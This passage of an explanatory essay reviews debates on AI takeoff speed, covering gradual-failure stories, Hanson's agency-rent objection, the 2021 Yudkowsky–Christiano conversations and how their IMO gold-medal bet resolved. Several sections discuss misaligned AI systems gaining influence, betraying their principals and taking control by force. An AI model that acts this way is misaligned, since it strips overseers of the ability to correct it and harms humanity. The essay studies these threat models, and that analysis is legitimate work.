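Clarke and Martin's main finding was that slow stories need assumptions about why people fail to prevent the harm. In a brain-in-a-box story, nobody can respond once the system is out, so that failure needs no further explanation. In a slow story, misaligned systems are in use for years while people try to correct them, sometimes after visible accidents, and there has to be a reason why so many companies and governments carry on anyway. Instead of very fast progress, these stories usually assume that competition puts anyone who stops at a disadvantage and that the response is too weak to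 solve the problem.

Gradual-failure stories assume more about people than sudden-takeover stories do, but they require less of the AI because it starts from a much stronger position. Which kind of story is more plausible depends on whether these assumptions about people are easier to believe than the sudden-takeover assumption about takeoff speed.

Clarke and Martin considered two historical comparisons, nuclear weapons and climate change. Nuclear weapons offered enormous military advantages, but the countries that had them didn't use them in every war where they might have helped. Ngo had similarly argued that an unprecedented harm should bring unprecedented support for preventing it. In the case of climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s,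 but emissions continued.

AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if people had a clear smaller example of the disaster, a short delay between a bad decision and its consequences, and confidence beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. Part I has none of these. The climate comparison fits it fairly well, because profits come before the harms and the harms are hard to trace to anyone. This argument is weaker for Part II and the Production Web, where systems misbehave openly before the catastrophe. Both require competition strong enough to keep companies deploying the systems after people have seen the danger.

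In slow stories, people also have more chances to stop. Suppose governments have five occasions to halt deployment, with an 80% chance of failing on each. If the occasions are independent, the chance of failing every time is only about 33%. But the same rivalry between states or companies might cause all five failures, and then the overall chance could be close to 80%. Critch's argument helps the slow stories most here, because one persistent pressure that causes every failure is much more plausible than a long list of separate mistakes.

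The strength of that pressure is hard to determine, though. Clarke and Martin first wrote that *Another (outer) alignment failure story* probably needs more competitive pressure than Part I, or somewhat faster progress, to explain why its more frequent accidents don't lead to a solution. In a follow-up the same month, they wrote that it assumes less pressure than Part I, because people in it put much more effort into patches. Both readings are reasonable, and they differ because competitive pressure in these stories is as strong as the plot requires and nobody has measured it independently.

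The phrase "or somewhat faster progress" also suggests that the slow stories still depend partly on speed. Suppose it takes two years to notice a fault, agree on a remedy and apply it. If capability doubles every two years, the systems will be twice as capable by the time the remedy is applied. If it doubles every three months, they will be 256 times as capable. People could respond equally competently in both cases and fail only in the second.

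Christiano said much the same about his 2021 story. He guessed that going from a "kind-of-weird" world to explosive progress would take 3 to 30 years, and he set the story near the 3-year end, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought the story would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff and significantly less scary with a much slower one, mostly because people would then have time to solve the problems. So gradual failure doesn't require a jump, but it becomes harder to believe the more years people have to correct problems.

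### Hanson's objection

Hanson, who had rejected the sudden-takeover story, wasn't convinced by the gradual-failure story either. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (April 2019), he treated Christiano's AI systems as agents in the economist's sense of someone you pay to act for you. An agent who knows things you don't can keep some of the value, which economists call an agency rent. Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the total value. In that case, if AI makes an activity twice as valuable, you lose twice as much to your agents but still come out ahead.

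He knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency problems to suggest that smarter agents leave their employers worse off, let alone catastrophically. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse on average with more capable ones.

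In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of child rulers who were deposed. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that agents betray their employers completely when they can get away with it, and that Hanson's evidence came from economies whose institutions punish betrayal. One commenter pointed out that a list of deposed child rulers is a selective sample. To show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, Armstrong would have to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones.

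Tom Davidson and his co-author gave a more detailed reply in the 2020 paper *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce contracts, and results from one model often don't carry over to another. The literature therefore gives little evidence either way about agents much smarter than the people they work for.

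Christiano said his story didn't need unusually large agency rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans would no longer be the only superpower. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Humans would still lose some of their share of influence over the future, and he thought they cared about that share too.

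Suppose humans start with 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems with 1%, and that human wealth grows by 10% a year while AI wealth grows by 40%. After 19 years, humans are about six times richer but own only half of the world's wealth, even though hiring an AI never made an employer poorer.

This answers Hanson's objection as he stated it, but it also changes the source of the catastrophe. Bad proxies and ordinary rents reduce human influence, and the large absolute losses come later, from conflict with systems that have become powerful. Hanson accepted that AI systems earning more than humans and eventually owning most capital was a well-known concern, but he didn't think Christiano had described it.

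Hanson's remaining disagreement was about warning signs. In a September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he said he expected to see concrete signs of problems before it was too late. Most gradual-failure stories also include such signs, but in them people treat the signs as separate faults to patch, or are unable to stop without falling behind.

### How soon force follows

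The question of conflict had already come up in the discussion under *What failure looks like*. A Vox article had described Part I as a future in which humans become irrelevant but don't necessarily die out. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, thought Christiano's wording systematically misled readers in this way by obscuring that AI systems end up controlling military force and taking everything from humanity, which can look very much like robot armies seizing power.

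Christiano agreed that he had failed to make the end state clear. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he accepted that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II. He defended Part I only as a description of the period that matters most. He thought that if developers' only difficulty is specifying goals, they can probably still build systems that avoid killing people for a while, so the world would look fine on video even after it had gone badly wrong. But he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before explosive progress, so a takeover by force would follow soon, perhaps in about a year. He wrote that "Part I is misleading" in that sense, since nobody would much care what happened in 2048 if there were a vast structure around the sun in 2050.

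The gradual story is much less gradual than its reputation suggests. Christiano expected a takeover to follow Part I within a time that many people would call sudden, although Clarke and Martin took Part I to involve no takeover at all. His remark about "several years" in the original post fits this expectation better than the common picture of a decline over generations. The slow part of the story is the handover of power before the takeover, and even that may not take long.

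Shulman also doubted that the world could stay half out of control. He argued that if AI is still fairly well aligned, people can use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse earlier damage, such as feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they have already lost the power to do that, they will lose almost all their remaining control. The exception he could imagine was a close balance between several centres of power, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control.

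## The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

*Takeoff speeds*, which Christiano published on his blog on 24 February 2018, sets out his case against a jump. He went through the arguments for fast takeoff one by one and concluded that all of them were consistent with continuous change. Yudkowsky replied on the afternoon of 14 September 2021, after Ngo had asked him to respond to the essay. He read through it in a Discord chat and typed his objections as he went. Christiano joined late that evening, and the two argued until after midnight.

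Yudkowsky and Christiano continued the debate a week later with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, and in October and November with Ngo, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah and others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, began publishing the almost unedited logs in November 2021. The series ended early in 2022 with an open discussion thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Both men lose patience more than once in the logs, and several arguments break off unfinished, so readers have to piece together each side's case from different days.

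### A slightly weaker AI comes first

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. He concludes that the most powerful systems will arrive in a world "where crazy stuff is already happening".

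Christiano expects people to use the earlier, weaker system because investors would want it. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and made huge profits in the meantime. Similarly, somebody could have spent less money sooner to gain a smaller but still large military advantage, and used it to seize what the later project owned. In the chat, Christiano also applied this argument to self-improvement. If one system can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that system would have reached superintelligence first.

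Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would have almost as much impact. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 10% of the impact, because new technology has to produce new abilities that then change the world, and either step can be abrupt. He asked where one could find an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also argued that no one had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

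The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are weaker than they look. The obvious worse version of Amazon is the early Amazon, an online bookshop that took decades to become today's company. Bitcoin was small and awkward to use for years. Neither changed the world much in its first form, and rivals had time to copy both. Yudkowsky's point holds better where an AI has to get past an opponent or a regulator, such as when it must hide its plans completely, because being nearly good enough may then be useless.

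*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the simpler example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, its makers get a paper into a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, even though the growth rate is the same.

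People can agree that progress is smooth on some curve and still disagree about whether that curve is informative. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the debate, pointed out that the GPT language models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts English text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from the scores which abilities would come with them, and that a slightly better score could be the difference between a toy and something useful. Yudkowsky added that many underlying trends might be smooth even as the world ended. Christiano, unimpressed, offered to predict the number of jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and said Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he rejected those too.

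Gwern's point allows for a sudden jump, since test scores can rise smoothly even as an AI crosses an important threshold. But it gives no reason to think that a particular threshold is close, or that crossing it would take an AI from minor usefulness to overwhelming power.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thought human evolution did give such a reason. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech", but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Human ancestors evolved brains suited to chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and much the same brains can build nuclear plants. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he inferred that some fairly small change must be enough to open up a huge range of new subjects, and that AI developers might find a similar one.

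Alexander put the timescales side by side. About 7 million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. AI research was then about 67 years old, and the same fraction of 67 years is

7/500 × 67 ≈ 0.9 years

He called the comparison very unlikely and forced. But if AI did develop on that schedule, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

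Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee argument in his essay. Natural selection wasn't favouring chimpanzees that were good at science, technology or passing on culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. A trait that hasn't been selected for can improve very quickly once selection starts. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so he expects them to make each simple improvement as soon as they can. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that designs ever more brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because its managers had ignored an obvious source of profit.

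Yudkowsky granted that aiming for usefulness should change the curve somewhat. Developers were already trying to build general systems, and GPT-3 could handle a wide variety of text, although he thought it shallower than a chimpanzee. But he argued that humans still prove that very general designs are possible and that a small step can lead to one. For Christiano to be right, developers would first have to find something less general that was good enough to double the world economy in four years, and nobody could be able to build anything much better in the meantime. Yudkowsky saw no argument in the essay that development would go so conveniently.

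In 2020, Ngo had separated Christiano's answer into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will keep pursuing every simple change that makes their systems much more capable. Ngo gave the first about a 50% chance of being true and the second about 30%.

He doubted the first because culture might not be worth much until other skills are in place. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable, and progress would have been abrupt even if evolution had selected for culture steadily.

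Against the second claim, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers had dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Researchers also leave the inner workings of a neural network to an automatic training process, and they may not know how to aim it at the skills they want. Training could then miss an important skill for much the same reasons that evolution did.

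Shah replied that evolution hadn't been selecting for culture, which is different from being bad at producing it. He compared this to a physicist who studies abstract algebra only when he needs it for general relativity. The physicist's algebra improves suddenly, but his physics, which is what he was working on, improves steadily. This is a good answer to the charge that developers are as careless as evolution, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point about training, because wanting a skill doesn't help developers much if they can't aim the training process at it.

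One commenter thought that Ngo should have changed his view a lot, given his own numbers. The commenter reasoned that if both claims have to be true and they are independent, Christiano's answer has only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo had shifted only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that with each further level of the argument, he became less sure that it was still about the right question.

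### Cheetahs and robot designers

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to evolution in November 2021 to discuss when general intelligence starts to give an advantage. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine an investor who wants fast animals. For almost all of history, that investor would have put money into cheetahs, because humans couldn't outrun them. Humans became faster only once they could build vehicles, very late in that history. Similarly, the research that leads to the decisive AI might look like a poor investment until shortly before that AI arrives, while investors fund specialised systems that work better in the meantime.

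Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was comparing the wrong jobs, because a cheetah corresponds to a robot. He expected general AI to make very profitable robots, but his case depended instead on when AI could help the engineers who design robots or the researchers who design AI. Evolution offers no parallel, because nobody was designing cheetahs. He expected AI to be mediocre at research before it was great at it, and thought even mediocre AI would be "spectacularly valuable". To Yudkowsky, an AI that could replace the designers sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or already had.

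They also disagreed about how useful a good brain is without tools. Christiano claimed that if you put a human brain in an elephant's body and gave evolution a little time to fit the two together, the resulting animal would beat ordinary elephants without using weapons. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux of their disagreement. People will notice and pay for early versions of general intelligence if it helps with almost everything from the start, but they may not if it takes a great deal of intelligence to beat a specialist at anything. Neither knew much zoology, and Christiano said he might change his mind if he learned more about how animals control their bodies.

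### The missing ingredient

In his essay, Christiano had asked for historical examples of a technology that hardly mattered until someone found its "secret sauce". Besides humans, Yudkowsky named the Wright Flyer, fission weapons, AlphaGo (the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016) and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

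Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed these cases a week later. Christiano distinguished innovations from industries. He argued that a small team can leap ahead in a field few people work on, but few people work on it because the results aren't worth much yet. Aeroplanes had to get much better than the Flyer before they mattered, and by then aviation was more like an industry. As a technology becomes more valuable, more people work on it, and giant leaps get harder.

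The atomic bomb was the hardest case for Christiano, who called it the outer limit of what looked plausible. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more before the bomb significantly improved destruction per dollar. That seems an odd measure for a weapon that could destroy a city in one raid. Yudkowsky answered that one could surely draw some graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual.

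AlphaGo was easier to check. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses). By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five, so AlphaZero was about 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and something for flaws in the ratings, but still settled on about 10 years, up from his estimate of about five at the start of the discussion.

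By Grace's measure, computer Go did jump ahead by roughly a decade's worth of progress. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had written most of the best programs. This explanation is plausible, but it makes his forecast for AI depend on how crowded the field is, as well as on how rare jumps are in general.

In November they also argued over a new paper describing EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of video. DeepMind's earlier MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky thought this, if true, might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". But MuZero had reached a higher standard of play, so the programs weren't directly comparable. Gwern estimated the real improvement at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of fourfold and twofold,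 which made another fourfold gain look ordinary. After Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked whether a fourfold gain should count against Christiano at all, Yudkowsky conceded that it shouldn't.

The day before he conceded, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's whole view relied on the decisive research taking place in the mainstream, where the money is. Christiano agreed that something like this was a "load-bearing assumption". He estimated that investment in language models in 2021 was three to four orders of magnitude below investment in semiconductors, and he expected any work close to transformative AI to attract far more than language models did then. A big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over its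 whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky thought this assumption required a world without secrets. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the right path to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would already know which path was right. He saw little sign that real societies are so alert. They hadn't built vaccine factories ready for a pandemic, and he thought even financial markets had been late to react to Covid, although many traders stood to profit from reacting early. He allowed that AI might still turn out to be a field where everyone knows which path is right and progress comes from many small improvements, but he objected to Christiano treating this as the default.

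Christiano also argued that no secret ingredient would suddenly take AI from narrow to general ability. He reasoned that if generality is very useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general AI will be weak. Yudkowsky found this very plausible but thought it proved much less than Christiano needed. He said an exciting first result might lead a company to use a hundred times as much computing power, and Christiano's argument didn't show that dangerous AI would then still be years away.

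### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano estimated takeoff speed from the point when AI's output in a field matches human output. If AI improves steadily, it will still be improving at about its earlier rate when it reaches that point. One can therefore predict how fast it will progress from there by estimating how long AI systems take to double their impact. Christiano thought this would take around a year rather than weeks.

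If AI contributes 1% as much to AI research as humans do, and its contribution doubles every year, it will catch up in 6.6 years. People would have years to see this coming, and when AI did catch up, research would be going only twice as fast as with humans alone. Christiano asked why AI would instead overtake humans at a time when its capability was doubling every ten seconds. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the human contribution to all of it in just over a minute.

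Events can still move quickly afterwards. In one of Christiano's examples, AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, all the doublings after the first take a total of one year.

Yudkowsky didn't accept that anyone could measure the speed of research in this way. He felt that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020 but couldn't say exactly what had gone faster. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power it takes to do a fixed task, or how much the results improve for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky said the first would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

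Christiano's estimate also depends on whether AI can do part of a researcher's job before it can do all of it. If research needs some last skill that AI lacks, AI's contribution could stay near zero until it gains that skill, then jump. Alexander thought this unlikely because there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work while a brilliant professor solves the hardest problems. Christiano did say that takeoff could be sudden even with smooth capability growth, because people might refuse to use AI for AI research, or be unable to, and then one day become willing.

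### Whether the economy would show it

Christiano's test depends on early AI affecting world output, but Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent most of that effect. He pointed out that rich countries already refuse to open their borders or build more houses, though he thought both would make them much richer. If building houses is illegal, he wrote, "so will be AIs building houses". Flawless machine translation might arrive years before human-level AI, but language is only one of the barriers to trade and to hiring people abroad.

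Yudkowsky also used the example of driverless cars. He argued that a car that can handle 99% of road situations is almost worthless on ordinary streets. A country could benefit immediately by building new, fenced-off cities where only these cars were allowed, but no country was doing so. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky has said, without joking, that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

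Christiano answered that AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. AI could also become a large part of the economy without changing most people's work. Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%.

Regulation also makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test, which Christiano said at the end of the first night was his main discovery from the conversation. Yudkowsky thought someone might unexpectedly build an AI that could end the world, but he didn't predict that anyone would unexpectedly build one that made a lot of money. Income was Christiano's best general measure of how important an AI was. If regulators hold income down, we can't infer much from steady revenue about whether capability is about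 to jump.

### The odds

Christiano's probabilities were closer to Yudkowsky's view than the debate made them sound. When a reader questioned his confidence, Christiano gave fast takeoff, by his own test, a probability of about 30%. He gave 10–20% to "the kind of crazier world Eliezer imagines", which is presumably part of that 30%. He gave similar odds to other strange futures, such as one with no explosion in growth, or one in which a single power halts growth before output doubles in four years.

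Christiano had meant the test to mark something faster than any historical precedent. A reader replied that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents in one set of estimates, around the agricultural revolution. In each, output doubled within some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong, although he was somewhat sceptical of the numbers. The early figures seem to rest largely on population estimates and an assumption that output per person barely changed.

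Readers moved a little towards Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave slow takeoff a 69% chance after the debate, about four points lower than before. Rafael Harth asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), and the median went from 5 to 7. Yudkowsky persuaded some of his audience, but no new evidence about takeoff had come in.

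Yudkowsky and Christiano had hoped to settle the matter with predictions, but this was difficult because both expected the next few years to look fairly normal. They eventually found one clear disagreement, about how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the closing thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a participant quotes Ngo's diagnosis that the discussions had run up against "different underlying attitudes towards high-level abstractions". He thought it would be more productive to try to work out Yudkowsky's conclusions from inside his worldview than to keep debating them.

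### For whom speed was a crux

Alexander explained why people cared about the answer. In a slow takeoff, AI is obviously transforming the world before the situation becomes desperate. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to get involved. But nobody is really in control, because the outcome depends mostly on ordinary political and economic competition. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI arrives while most people still think it is thirty years away. Researchers must work out how to align it beforehand, without trial and error. But whoever builds it first controls the whole process and can do everything right without lobbying a government.

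This last advantage exists only if the AI obeys its makers. In the sudden-takeover story it doesn't, so nobody is in control. Alexander concluded that people who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance and more about being able to steer governments and companies.

Speed could therefore change what someone should do without changing how worried they should be. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Raemon found Christiano's world potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's. If the world keeps changing before the decisive moment, a plan made now may be useless by the time anyone can use it. Dull, badly behaved AI systems might also kill everyone before a superintelligence existed. If people fixed those systems, they would still have to deal with the superintelligence.

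Yudkowsky repeatedly granted a slower path and said that it made no difference. He imagined a group using language models on Twitter to persuade voters to accept open borders and more housing, so that world output doubles over four years before anyone builds the AI that ends the world. He commented, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He said the same about a company that sells a superhuman translator for six months first. In a follow-up the next day, he considered a world in which AI arrives through many small innovations that everyone can see coming, and still expected everybody to die.

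Yudkowsky gave only part of the reason in this exchange. In MIRI's summary of a conversation from earlier that month, he says the field had made almost no progress on alignment and that he had no promising ideas for changing this. If nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, a few more years of warning may not help. But he didn't show that researchers would remain just as ignorant on a slower path, where they would have years to study weaker systems. He also told Christiano that much of the threat came from AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted", so suddenness did matter to his view of the danger.

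Christiano told Yudkowsky and Cotra that the danger from misalignment was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He argued that bioengineering would probably wipe out humanity only if somebody competent set out to do it, whereas people who build powerful AI will create competitors with different goals unless they make a deliberate effort not to. In his view, this is true at any speed, and a fast takeoff just makes it more useful to prepare in advance. He also said that his own 2021 failure story would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff. The two statements are compatible if speed affects whether people solve the problem in time but has little to do with why the problem exists.

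So both men thought misaligned AI was dangerous regardless of takeoff speed. Christiano's view of the form a catastrophe would take did depend on speed, since he had written that a fast enough takeoff would lead to something closer to the stereotype of a sudden takeover. Yudkowsky thought slow economic growth would only postpone the sudden ending. He expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" even if AI came from small, widely known innovations. This is close to the counterexample described earlier, someone who stops expecting jumps but still expects a sudden takeover, though Yudkowsky never stopped expecting jumps and was only saying what he would believe if he did.

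## How the predictions made in 2021 turned out

Christiano wanted to settle the argument with forecasts. Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people with Christiano's view, and Christiano replied that nobody could say this without making some kind of prediction. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. They then spent a good deal of time looking for a disagreement they could test before the world ended, and found very little.

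### Why bets were hard to find

Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about the end point of AI development. He compared early AI to something climbing through a turbulent atmosphere, and said he was more confident about what would happen once it got above the turbulence. He expected Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, to be followed by various jumps in capability over the years and some imitators, a forecast that almost any history of programming tools would fit. He then asked what Christiano predicted differently.

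Christiano also thought large jumps were always possible, though they became less likely as more people worked on a problem. If he gave each of ten surprises a 10% chance, one of them happening would be consistent with his forecasts.

Yudkowsky named three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano rejected two of them: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model before the danger from AI reached a crisis point. The third was the world economy doubling within four years. Christiano instead gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Four years of 10% growth would raise output by only 46%, so this condition is much easier to meet than his test for slow takeoff.

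Even this bet had a flaw, because Yudkowsky could win it only by waiting until 2045 or when the world was about to end and the money would be of little use to him. Christiano suggested paying out early if, for example, growth reached 50% in one year after less than 10% the year before, but he found that unsatisfying too.

### The Mathematics Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a disagreement about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Christiano first thought this was "significantly more than 5 years away". After a reader mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave it about an 8% chance by 2025, Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

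Christiano then looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and raised his estimate. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four problems, and an AI would have several years to get an easy set. He published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to earn a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance of this below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, using a rule that usually picked problem 6 as the hardest. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

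Google's systems reached silver standard in 2024 by solving four of the six problems, though they took longer than contestants are allowed. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each company's model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Both were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced the result on 21 July. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers.

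The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with human scores, or with each other, unless the companies had disclosed their methods in advance. He noted that a team of students would also do much better if its leader could give them several days, rewrite the questions or submit only the best of six answers. Christiano had addressed several of these points before the contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said a system could write many proofs and choose one itself, but its makers couldn't run it a hundred times and report the best run, or adjust it after seeing the problems.

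Christiano accepted the result, and the market paid out to those who had bet on gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* called the outcome less than clear-cut because the hardest problem went unsolved. But whether an AI would solve that problem was a separate prediction, and Yudkowsky won the bet he and Christiano had made.

### How far one result should move a reader

A result favours one forecaster over another to the extent that he thought it more likely. If a reader starts with some odds on Yudkowsky's view against Christiano's, then

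odds afterwards = odds before × (Yudkowsky's probability of the result ÷ Christiano's probability)

For the gold medal, this likelihood ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in his favour would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit. He stood to lose much more credit than he could gain, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely and he gave it the lower probability.

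Even doubling the odds is probably too large an update. One commenter pointed out that neither man had studied the question for long and suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead. Christiano basically agreed that readers shouldn't double their odds. The table shows both updates.

| Belief in Yudkowsky's view before | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10.4% |
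| 30% | 46% | 31% |
| 50% | 67% | 51% |
| 80% | 89% | 81% |

There are signs that the two men's odds had little to do with their views on takeoff, which would make the smaller figure closer to the truth. Metaculus forecasters had given the same 8% as Christiano. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and thought most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Christiano blamed part of his error on overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are. He added that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most, where a mistake was most likely. But he also said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so the pace did surprise him.

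The gold medal surprised other people more. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces forecasts of when AI would first win one. The median forecast was 2043 in July 2021 and moved to 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, guessed in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems.

But progress can be much faster than expected without a jump. Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that the best general language models could already solve two of the six problems on a comparable American contest. Afterwards, its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the six IMO problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five that the models solved were rated between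 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's specialised system had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and its newer language model had solved one rated 30 in May. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals showed greater reliability but no new ability.

So the medal came from a set of problems that was unusually uneven in difficulty, and AI reached it through a series of intermediate results. The contest would have been much more informative if its last problem had been rated 35 or 40. AI has since become much better at the hardest problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

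Christiano had written in 2022 that the bet would provide little evidence about continuity, because AI theorem proving had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate and his claim about smooth progress applied to crowded fields with a lot of investment, which theorem proving was not. Even so, he planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold, because a win would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual increases in model size. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.3, slightly more than the credit he offered Yudkowsky.

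The way the medals were won gives mixed support for that update. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the result came from an idea few people had believed in, which sounds like Yudkowsky's picture of research. But two large companies reached the same score in the same week by somewhat different methods, and a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs. If the result had depended on an idea that only one company had, that company would have been ahead of the others. After the result, a reader of Christiano's post said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

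### Coding assistants

After Yudkowsky described Codex as popping into existence at a surprisingly high level, Christiano made a more direct prediction about continuity. He thought the 2021 version was an impressive demonstration but still not useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before the end.

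Coding assistants have clearly become useful. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure capability. We also can't tell from it whether progress was smooth. If the share started at 3%, the ratio of AI-written to human-written code rose about 130-fold in 15 months. That could have been seven steady doublings, about one every two months, or one abrupt change after a particularly good model came out.

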